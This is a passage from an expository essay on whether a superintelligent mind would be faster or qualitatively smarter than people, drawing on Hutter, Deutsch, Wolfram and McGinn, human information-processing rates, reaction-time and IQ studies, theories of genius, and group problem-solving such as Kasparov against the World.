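| What speeds up | Results per day | Her thinking time for each result |
|---|---|---|
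| Nothing | 1 | 8 hours |
| Only the laboratory | 10 | 48 minutes |
| Only the researcher | 1 | 80 hours |
| Both | 10 | 8 hours |

If only her laboratory speeds up, her decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. If she speeds up but the laboratory doesn't, she can reason more about each result, but she waits longer, by her own sense of time, for the next one. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much a mind can do with limited information, though he finds this less clear than the limit on how much information a slow mind can use. If both speed up, her work goes exactly as before. She would notice the change only by looking at an outside clock, and people outside would seem slower to her, "but not dumber".

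Speed and intelligence can therefore vary separately. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. In noughts and crosses, nobody can outplay a perfect player, so being faster only lets that player move sooner. He also asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent.

But he finds no clear boundary between a faster mind and a smarter one. Many AI programs can give an answer whenever they are stopped, and a better one if they have run longer. If such a program plays chess against the clock, doubling its speed lets it look further ahead and choose better moves, so its opponent sees it as a stronger player rather than a quicker one. With enough computing power, a program could follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly, though no computer will ever do this in practice.

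AIXI is Hutter's general version of the perfect player. It is a mathematical ideal that would need infinite computing power and would get the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure he cites. Other programs eventually stop improving, however much computing power they get. Extra speed can therefore improve the quality of a mind's thinking, but only if its methods can use the speed.

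If intelligence has an upper limit, minds that reach it can differ only in speed and in the information they have. Hutter points out that if people were already near that limit, they could record a society of much faster minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. He doubts that people are that close but says he can't rule it out.

### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

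The British physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts that people differ in kind from dogs but denies that anything could differ in kind from people in the same way. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him, *David Deutsch*, he says a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself because it has no concept of making matters worse for a while to get out. Deutsch calls people universal explainers because they can create new explanations on any subject.

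Deutsch starts his argument with hardware. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he writes that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process as closely as anyone likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". Any brain, even an alien or artificial one, is a physical object, so a general-purpose computer could imitate it. A person with enough pencils, paper and patience could carry out the computer's program by hand. Any hardware advantage must therefore be in speed or memory, and people can add to both by building computers.

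Deutsch applies this to special talents as well. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He could say the same about the people in Bostrom's example who can't recognise a tune.

The British astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch responds in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in a discussion thread titled *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. If the limit is speed or memory, Deutsch argues, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no such aid could help, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

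He told Patel that physicists could understand even an uncomputable law of physics. They could write it as f(x) and study its properties, although they could not always calculate its value.

Deutsch's position allows for a superintelligence that is more capable than people are today. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge. A superintelligence might know things that would take people centuries to learn, but in his view people could eventually learn anything it knows. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron.

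The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other speaker in Walker's dialogue, thinks of intelligence as a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments, and sees little reason to expect one mechanism to do everything well. Deutsch replies that general-purpose machines often replace specialized ones anyway. Manufacturers used to build special circuits for washing machines, but now find it cheaper to program a universal chip. Both agree that learning about the world requires experiments, which take time however fast a machine thinks.

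### Following the steps and getting the point

In reply to Deutsch, one commenter in the discussion thread points out that a truly universal computer needs infinite memory, which no human has, and that limited memory restricts the concepts a mind can entertain. To follow the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped," for example, a reader has to remember the mouse and the cat until she reaches their verbs. If she can keep track of only five unfinished phrases at once, she won't understand a sentence with six, however slowly she reads.

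A pencil removes that limit, because she can write down the unfinished phrases. Deutsch's defenders in the thread say that people can likewise create whatever memory they need. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a blog post critical of Deutsch, objects that this changes the subject, because a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence. That depends partly on whether the pencil or computer counts as part of the person. The objection is stronger against implants that change how someone thinks than against a notebook.

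Bostrom's reading group discussed an awkward consequence of universality for his own account. If people can solve every computable problem by carrying out the steps of a program, a quality superintelligence might be nothing more than a very fast human. The steps can take a very long time, though. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so if someone does 10¹² operations by hand, one per second without stopping, the work takes

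10¹² ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 31,700 years.

Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a language model does about 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token. People could do this calculation by hand in principle, but not in practice. At one operation a second, eight hours a day, every day, it would take about 2,400 consecutive 40-year careers, and one slip in every million steps would introduce a million errors. A machine that does 10¹⁴ operations a second needs a hundredth of a second.

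The 2,400 workers would also have no idea what the token meant. One commenter in the thread writes that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it. If he forgot a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again. As with Searle's room, the whole system might understand something that the person following the rules does not.

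alanf, a commenter who defends Deutsch, replies that Deutsch never equated explaining with computing. That seems right, since Deutsch discusses possible levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer. But it leaves his conclusion with less support. The theory of computation guarantees that a person with enough time and paper can follow any program. It does not guarantee that she can understand every explanation. Deutsch needs a further claim, that the human ability to explain has no limits of its own, and he told Patel that this is a philosophical theory which no experiment could prove wrong.

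Someone might also need to find the program before following it. If a new idea takes 1,000 bits to write down, a blind search would have about 10³⁰¹ texts to check, far more than the physical limits on computing allow. A mind that found the idea by a better method would, in principle, still only be faster, but by that standard almost every difference in ability between universal minds is a difference in speed.

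### Would a bigger brain have new concepts?

Stephen Wolfram agrees with Deutsch that computing power in general has no higher levels. He holds that nearly all systems above a low threshold can carry out equally sophisticated computations. But in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (Wolfram, 2025), he argues that brains have the more specific task of turning large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions, and that size may matter a great deal for that task.

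Wolfram's main example is language. Humans have about 100 billion neurons and can combine words into sentences with endlessly many meanings. He puts a cat at 100 million or so and notes that cats don't seem able to do this. Dogs can learn single words such as "sit", but they don't build sentences from them. Wolfram asks what ability a brain with 100 trillion neurons might have that is as far beyond language as language is beyond single words.

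A smarter mind might have many more concepts than ours. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram wonders whether that number reflects the size of our brains. It may not, because people name only what they want to talk about. They could invent words for every detailed pattern of clouds, for example, but haven't needed to. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of patterns that behave like concepts, most of which have no name in any human language, though Wolfram isn't sure that these patterns are useful outside the network.

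Whether new concepts help depends on the problem. One example where they do is a row of on-off cells like those Finzi and colleagues gave to language models, but with a different rule. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, and otherwise turns off. Working out one cell's state after 1,024 steps row by row requires filling in more than half a million cells. Someone who understands the pattern only has to check two cells in the starting row, 1,024 places to the left and right. The cell will be on if exactly one of those two was on. Similar shortcuts exist for other numbers of steps.

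Wolfram calls regularities like this "pockets of computational reducibility" and thinks science progresses by finding more of them. A bigger brain might keep more of them in mind at once and so make better predictions. A computationally irreducible process allows no shortcuts, so any mind has to do the same work to get the answer, and can get it sooner only by taking each step faster.

For any particular process, however, it is hard to know which case applies. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the centre column of rule 30, which the language models failed to learn, or proved that none exists. A process that looks irreducible to people might be simple for a mind with the right concept.

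The comparison between cats and people is also weak evidence about minds smarter than ours. Cat and human brains differ in much more than size, and Bostrom's examples of elephants and whales suggest that size alone doesn't produce language. Wolfram notes that animals with smaller brains usually react more quickly, so bigger brains aren't generally faster either. He is fairly hopeful that people could understand minds larger than their own. Cats can't learn algebra, but people already have a general theory of computation that may apply to any mind.

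### Could some ideas be closed to us?

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some true theories may be permanently beyond human understanding. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory, however much time it has. A theory closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to a person, and McGinn saw no reason to think the series ends with humans.

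His main example was consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. People learn about their experiences through introspection, but not about the brain. When they study the brain, they learn about cells and signals, and can explain what they observe there without mentioning experience. He thought neither method could lead to a concept that connects the brain to experience.

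McGinn's missing theory describes an ordinary fact of nature, and a different mind might find it easy. That answers part of Deutsch's complaint about the supernatural. In his reply to Rees, Deutsch goes from "people cannot explain this" to "this has no explanation", which doesn't follow.

Deutsch's better objection, in the Patel interview, is that anyone can declare a problem beyond us, so the claim needs an explanation. Mathematicians can give one for undecidable problems because they have proofs. McGinn also offers a reason, but it depends on knowing in advance what kinds of concepts people can form. Physicists have often formed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that would have been hard to imagine from everyday observation.

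The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey understands neither the questions of physics nor the answers, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. That is a real difference, but someone who can ask a question may still be unable to understand the answer. A ten-year-old can understand what Fermat's last theorem says, even though almost no adult can follow its proof. Some ten-year-olds do grow up to follow it, however, so failure to understand something now is poor evidence of closure.

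### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on how minds work. A better method can do in one step what a poorer one does in half a million. Some people will call a mind that uses the better method faster and others will call it smarter, and no experiment could show that either group is wrong. An experiment also couldn't settle whether a person with an implant still has the same kind of mind, or whether a gap of 10³⁰¹ steps is "only" a matter of speed.

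Other disagreements are about facts, including whether there is another threshold like language above the human level, whether a given process has a shortcut, and whether any explanation is closed to people. Hutter's slow-motion recording suggests a way to test the last of these. Suppose a superhuman mind made a discovery and people received the full record of its work, with as much time, teaching and computing help as they wanted. If they could then answer new what-if questions about the discovery, it was never closed to them. Failure wouldn't settle the question, because Deutsch could always say that they needed longer.

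But passing this test would show only that people can understand the discovery, not that they could have made it. A good student can learn in a term what took Isaac Newton years to find, but that doesn't make the student Newton's equal. Deutsch could be right that no explanation is beyond people, and a better mind could still find explanations that people would not reach in the time they have.

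## Do geniuses process more information than other people?

If some people find explanations sooner because their minds run faster, careful timing should show it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected timings from laboratories, computer games and memory contests, and concluded that people, including champions, process only about 10 bits per second.

### Ten bits per second

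Their method is to count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute. A keyboard has dozens of characters, but English is so predictable that each new one carries only about one bit, so the typist's throughput is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

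Hitting a key harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same. Typists rely on the predictability of English, so they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, before making any moves.

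| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing between keys in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English (expert) | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft (professional) | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube (record holder) | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
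| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

These figures from Zheng and Meister span a factor of ten, partly because people count information in different ways. Speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The rate also depends on the task. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) put the capacity of the processes that decide what gets attention at 3 to 4 bits per second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had people follow a moving target and found that their information rate rose as the task got harder.

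Someone who needs a quarter of an hour to memorise a pack of cards takes in about 0.25 bits per second. The record holder is 70 times faster, but still takes in information no faster than an ordinary person reading. Memory athletes usually turn the items into images and place them along a familiar route, so much of their advantage comes from a method that others can learn. Zheng and Meister also discuss an artist who draws whole cityscapes after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second.

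### What the count leaves out

The eye receives far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensing cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the six million in each eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives much lower figures of about a million bits per second leaving the eye and 10,000 reaching the cells where the visual cortex receives its input. By either account, nearly all of the signal is lost before anyone acts on it. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million to one and consider it unexplained. They suspect much of it arises because the senses work in parallel while people think about one thing at a time. Even a chess grandmaster examines possible moves one after another.

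Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the signals people use to stand and walk, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published their objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 under the title *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

Zheng and Meister had anticipated a related objection, that the brain might absorb a lot unconsciously, and answered it by pointing to an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to a world where lines ran in a 40-degree range instead of 180, they learned only about two bits. This is a fair reply about what the brain learns from experience, but it doesn't show how much computation a person needs to stay upright.

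Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how the low figure can coexist with complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn next, and that choice takes a few bits. Muscles, touch and practised reflexes then carry out the turn, but the figure doesn't include their work. A short sentence can likewise convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's language and history. Jiang adds that people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that behaviour doesn't reveal, and that nobody yet knows how fast it is.

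Behavioural throughput can give absurd results for hard thinking. Suppose a chess position allows 32 moves that seem equally likely to an onlooker, so that each choice carries five bits of information. A beginner who moves after five seconds has a throughput of one bit per second. A grandmaster who thinks for five minutes has a sixtieth of that. The grandmaster has done far more work on the position, but throughput measures only the move chosen and the time taken.

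### A gigabyte in forty years

At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over 40 years, a person takes in

10 × 57,600 × 14,610 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁹ bits,

or about one gigabyte. Zheng and Meister get just under four gigabytes for someone who absorbs information day and night for a century. They estimate that the brain's connections could store up to 50 terabytes, so storage space is probably not what holds people back.

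By the same calculation, Albert Einstein had taken in about 0.7 gigabytes when he published special relativity in 1905, at 26. Every other 26-year-old physicist had taken in about as much, and a colleague of 52 had taken in twice as much. If the total made the difference, older physicists would routinely outdo younger ones. What Einstein had read and thought about obviously mattered, but that concerns which information he took in rather than how much.

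The gigabyte estimate is rough, and unconscious learning could raise it, but presumably for nearly everyone. Explaining genius by total intake would require evidence that a few people absorb many times more than the rest, and the record holders show no sign of that.

### Reaction times and test scores

Small differences in speed could still matter if they add up over many steps of thought. Psychologists have looked for them with a task that the British psychologist William Hick studied in 1952. A light comes on and the participant presses the matching key. Hick found that the time taken rises with the information in the choice. With n equally likely lights, a common form of *Hick's law* is

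reaction time = a + b log₂ n,

where a is the time needed when there is no choice to make and b is the extra time for each bit.

*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports tests of 2,196 people in the west of Scotland. The 30-year-olds took 290 milliseconds on average to press a single button and 539 to press the right one of four. Choosing among four buttons requires two more bits of information and added 249 milliseconds, a rate of about 8 bits per second. The same calculation gives about 5 bits per second for the 69-year-olds.

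Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 50 years of research on mental speed and intelligence in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*. For *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) gave 200 volunteers, mostly students, a general intelligence test and a Hick task, which measures reaction time. The correlations between reaction time and intelligence scores are negative because people with shorter reaction times tend to score higher.

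| Source | People | Task | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheppard and Vernon | 53,542, in 172 studies | From one key to a choice of eight | −0.22 to −0.40 |
| Der and Deary | 2,196 | One button | −0.27 to −0.32 |
| Der and Deary | 2,196 | Choice of four buttons | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| Borter and colleagues | 200 | One, two and four keys combined | −0.42 |

The first row gives the range Der and Deary report from the review. Its sample size is for the whole review, which also covered many other measures of speed.

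Mental speed is related to test scores, and the evidence for this is about as strong as any in the field. But speed predicts scores only roughly, since a correlation of −0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in them. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people who react faster than about 98% of the population would score about 112 on average. Der and Deary also found that simple reaction time predicts differences among low scorers better than differences among high scorers, which makes it a poor way to identify a genius.

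The slope b is the part of Hick's law closest to throughput, since a small b means that a person handles each extra bit quickly. In the 1960s it seemed the part most likely to be linked to intelligence. Later studies found that average reaction time predicts intelligence test scores better than the slope, possibly because the slope is a difference between two noisy measurements and so is noisier than either.

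Many intelligence tests also have time limits, which reward speed directly. Der and Deary's test allowed ten minutes for 65 questions. When Borter and colleagues statistically separated reasoning from the effect of the time limit, the correlation with mental speed fell slightly. The part of reaction time that grew with the number of choices was still correlated with reasoning, while basic speed was correlated only with getting through more of the test. This result is more favorable to the idea behind the slope, but it comes from a much smaller sample.

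### Slower on the hard problems

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data on 1,176 young adults who had taken a test with no time limit. It had 24 visual puzzles, arranged from easy to hard, in which participants had to work out the hidden rule behind a pattern. Higher scorers were faster to answer the first eight puzzles correctly but slower on the other sixteen.

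The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers might have had longer average times only because they reached harder puzzles. Schirner and colleagues ruled this out by comparing times on each puzzle separately. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers timed only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a hard puzzle right may have guessed quickly.

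The team also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. In the models, closer synchrony between regions made decisions slower but more often correct, because the circuits held partial results and gathered more evidence before reaching a decision. With less synchrony, they reached decisions too early. This mechanism is plausible, but the brain measurements behind it were only weakly related to the participants' behavior. A person's average connectivity had a correlation of 0.13 with time taken and almost none with general intelligence.

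*Working memory* holds on to partial results. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head might work out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and keep that in mind while she works out 47 × 6 = 282. If she forgets the 1,410, she has to start again, however fast she multiplies. Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal, in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990), found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between reasoning and working memory. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues, in *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005), combined 86 samples and found a much lower correlation of about 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence.

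Speed and working memory may not be competing explanations, however. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes the argument that a faster mind can refresh more items in working memory before they fade. But if speed were the basic cause, training it should improve other abilities too, and Schirner and colleagues report that such training doesn't improve performance on tests people haven't practised.

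### What became of the brightest children

In 1921 the American psychologist Lewis Terman began looking for the most intelligent schoolchildren in California, so that he could follow them through life. Teachers nominated pupils and his assistants tested them. He ended up with about 1,500, most of whom had IQs of at least 140.

The children in Terman's study did very well on the whole. In *The Discovery and Encouragement of Exceptional Talent* (1954), Terman reported that the roughly 800 men in the group had published 67 books and more than 1,400 professional articles by about age 40, and held over 150 patents. None of the children won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom his team had tested and turned away did. William Shockley shared the physics prize in 1956 for his part in inventing the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won it in 1968 for his work on elementary particles.

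Terman's group could easily have produced no Nobel winners even if a high IQ greatly improved the odds of winning, so this story doesn't prove, as people often claim, that IQ has nothing to do with genius. Suppose that one American in 500,000 of that generation won a science Nobel, and that children in Terman's range were 100 times as likely to win as anyone else. A group of 1,500 would then be expected to produce 0.3 winners, and would have about a 74% chance of producing none. Russell Warne, Ross Larsen and Jonathan Clark reached a similar conclusion in 2020, in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*. Missing Shockley and Alvarez does show that a strict cut-off on one childhood test will exclude some people who go on to do exceptional work.

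Terman's more telling comparison was between the 150 most successful men in the group and the 150 least successful. Their childhood IQs were nearly the same, but the successful men had been rated as more persistent, more confident and more settled in their aims. Findings like this encouraged the *threshold hypothesis*, which holds that above a certain IQ, often put at 120, more intelligence makes no difference to creative achievement. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that a test designed for ordinary children may not distinguish between very able ones.

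The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided that problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT. Even very bright children get widely different scores on this exam, which is designed for university applicants. The study has followed more than 5,000 people. In *Top 1 in 10,000* (2001), David Lubinski and colleagues reported on 320 of them who scored at that level. They were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

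Gregory Park, Lubinski and Camilla Benbow directly tested the threshold hypothesis in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008). They followed 1,586 participants for over 25 years and compared them only with others who had the same level of degree. Among people with doctorates and among those with lesser degrees, those who had scored higher on the SAT before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

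That is hard to reconcile with a threshold at an IQ of 120, at least for patents and publications. A high early score may also have helped by getting people into special courses and better universities. Whether there is a threshold also depends on what counts as creative. In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013) tested 297 people and found thresholds for how well they came up with original ideas, but none for their creative achievements.

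Even at the very top, though, ability leaves most of the difference unexplained. The United States has about four million 13-year-olds, so some 400 are in the top 1 in 10,000. Perhaps half a dozen Americans win a science Nobel in a typical year. Even if all of them came from that group, fewer than one in 50 of its members would ever win.

### Is genius ordinary thinking?

The physicist Eugene Wigner went to school in Budapest with the mathematician John von Neumann and later knew Einstein at Princeton. In his *Recollections*, as told to Andrew Szanton and published in 1992, Wigner says that nobody he had known had a mind as quick as von Neumann's. But he thought Einstein's understanding was deeper, and he called Einstein's mind "more penetrating and more original". Wigner had watched both men work, and he saw speed and depth as different abilities. This is only one friend's account, though,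 and Einstein's reputation for depth may have influenced it.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, saw no need for a separate faculty to explain creativity. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958), they argued that creative thought is problem-solving in which the result is new, the problem is vague at first and the thinker has to be persistent and unconventional. Simon later helped develop BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, it found Kepler's third law, that the square of the year is proportional to the cube of the distance. For Jupiter, whose year is 11.86 times Earth's and whose distance is 5.20 times Earth's, 11.86² and 5.20³ both come to about 141. Kepler took many years to find the law, but he also had to decide which quantities to compare, while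 BACON's designers gave it the right two.

Simon's work on chess suggests how people with similar throughput can think so differently. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), he and William Chase showed players a position for five seconds. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, but did hardly better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and by one estimate they know about 50,000 such patterns. Identifying one of 50,000 patterns takes only 15.6 bits, but it lets a master recall several pieces at once and often a good move. A person who has stored more patterns can therefore do much more with the same ten bits per second.

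The psychologist Robert Weisberg has argued since *Creativity: Genius and Other Myths* (1986) that famous discoveries consist of ordinary steps. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, took the method of building models from the chemist Linus Pauling, who had already found a helix in proteins. They also drew on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray measurements of DNA. Each step towards the double helix makes sense given what they knew, but the same is true of most discoveries in hindsight. Pauling was at least as good at the method, yet he published an incorrect, three-stranded structure for DNA.

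Another possibility is that geniuses simply try more things. In *Origins of Genius* (1999), Dean Keith Simonton developed the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that creative thought works like evolution, by producing many variations and keeping the few that succeed. The variations are "blind", meaning the thinker can't tell beforehand which will work. This resembles Ashby's view of genius as selection, but puts more emphasis on the number of attempts. If every paper has a 1 in 200 chance of being great, a scientist who writes 20 has about a 10% chance of at least one great paper, and one who writes 200 has a 63% chance.

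Citation records support part of this. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of her papers, which looks like luck. But they found that some scientists' papers are consistently cited more than others', by a factor that stays much the same throughout a career. The odds of writing a highly cited paper therefore differ from person to person, and the number of papers a scientist writes doesn't fully explain who succeeds.

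In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a space of possible ideas from changing the space itself, which she thought the most radical ideas require. For two thousand years, mathematicians worked within Euclid's geometry, where the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees. No search through Euclid's theorems, however fast, would turn up a triangle with a larger sum, because that requires changing the axioms.

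The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins replied in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006) that changing the space can be described as a search through a space of possible spaces. Ashby could make a similar reply. Both replies seem formally right, but neither explains how a searcher knows which rules are worth changing.

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that a genius produces original work that follows no existing rule, and can't explain where the ideas came from. The work must also serve as a model for others, because nonsense can be original too. His account only partly supports the view that genius is more than processing, because he confined genius to the fine arts. He argued that Newton could lay out every step of his reasoning for others to learn, as Homer could not, and that the greatest scientist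 therefore differs only in degree from a hard-working imitator.

Kant conflates the steps that justify a result with the steps that led to it. A student can follow the finished theory of general relativity from beginning to end, but Einstein reached it in a much less orderly way. In a notebook from 1912 and 1913, he wrote down equations very close to the ones he published almost three years later, in November 1915. He rejected them at the time, partly because he wrongly believed that they couldn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

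## Can many minds or many attempts replace one genius?

Suppose a genius would solve a certain problem at the first attempt, while an ordinary researcher has one chance in a thousand. A thousand ordinary researchers might then do instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that they all fail. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success. With p = one in a billion, they give a chance of about one in a million. An even chance takes roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is about 700 in the first case and 700 million in the second.

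### Different attempts and a way to tell which is right

The formula works only if attempts fail independently, but people who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nobody who holds a popular assumption can solve a problem, and there is a 1% chance that the whole profession has dropped that assumption. Each researcher has a 10% chance of success, but only if the assumption has been dropped. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is now about 1% instead of 63%.

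Someone also has to recognise the right answer, and Einstein failed to recognise the right equations in his notebook. Even a fairly good check may not be enough. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and one in a hundred wrong answers. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, she will accept about eleven answers on average, and about ten of them will be wrong.

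Recognising partial progress can save far more effort than adding people. If a discovery takes three steps, and a researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each one right, trying all three at once succeeds once in a billion tries. If she can confirm each step before starting the next, she needs about 3,000 tries on average. Ashby's searcher saved effort in the same way, by settling one component at a time. The three steps still have to happen in order, however many people work on each.

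### When a group matches its best member

The American psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), classified tasks by how the members' contributions combine.

| Type of task | Example | What the group can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Shovelling snow | The sum of what its members can do |
| Compensatory | Guessing a room's temperature | An average, usually better than most members' guesses |
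| Disjunctive | Solving a puzzle with one right answer | As much as its best member |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain roped together | As much as its weakest member |

The temperature example comes from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Averaging works in that case because some people guess too high and others too low. It wouldn't have helped anyone find the double helix, since nobody can average a thousand proposed structures for DNA into a correct one.

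Finding a proof or a theory is mostly a disjunctive task, because one success is enough. If four people each have a 70% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, while the chance that all four do is 24%. The lecture notes *Task performance* point out that even on a disjunctive task, a group matches its best member only if it recognises who that is. Steiner called the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does "process loss", and attributed it to poor coordination and weak motivation.

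Groups can also do better than their best member. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave students a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits, and let them test it by proposing sums. Groups of three or more cracked the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, partly because they proposed more informative sums. Such results don't generalise easily. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, notes that it is still unclear when groups outperform independent workers.

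### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a team of internet voters. Chess is hard for a crowd because a single bad move can lose the game, even if the voters find good moves most of the time.

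Microsoft, which hosted the game, therefore had four young players recommend moves to the World team and gave voters a bulletin board to discuss them. One of the four, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with other people's suggestions and refutations. Fifty thousand people form about 1.25 billion pairs, so they could not all talk to one another, but each of them could read one tree. Much stronger players, including Russian grandmasters, began sending Krush their ideas. Voters chose her recommendation at every move from the 10th to the 50th. The 10th move had not appeared in any recorded game.

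Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move. It made its losing mistake at move 54, when voters followed Krush's advice instead of playing a move recommended by another of the four analysts, which would have held the draw.

Kasparov consulted two colleagues and read the World team's public discussion. The World team used chess computers, and its best ideas came mainly from a few strong players. So the match wasn't simply one mind against many. But a crowd in which nobody was Kasparov's equal still came within a few moves of a draw, and how the team was organised seems to be a large part of the reason.

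### Why scientists work in teams

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents for *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). Science and engineering papers had an average of 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By the end of the period, a team's paper in those fields was 6.3 times as likely as a lone author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams had overtaken lone authors in producing exceptionally cited work even in fields where lone authors once led. Self-citation explained only a small part of the teams' advantage.

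*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) attributes the change to the accumulation of knowledge, which forces newcomers to study for longer or learn about less. Jones found that American inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and that they were becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. On this account, scientists form teams because no one person can learn everything the work requires. This doesn't mean that a team thinks better than a person who knew it all would.

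A team also combines its members' knowledge slowly, because specialists can share what they know only by talking or writing to each other. If an insight depends on one fact known to a chemist and another known to a geologist, it may never occur to either of them, because neither knows to ask about the other's fact. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have the same problem unless its members could share knowledge much faster than people do.

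### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

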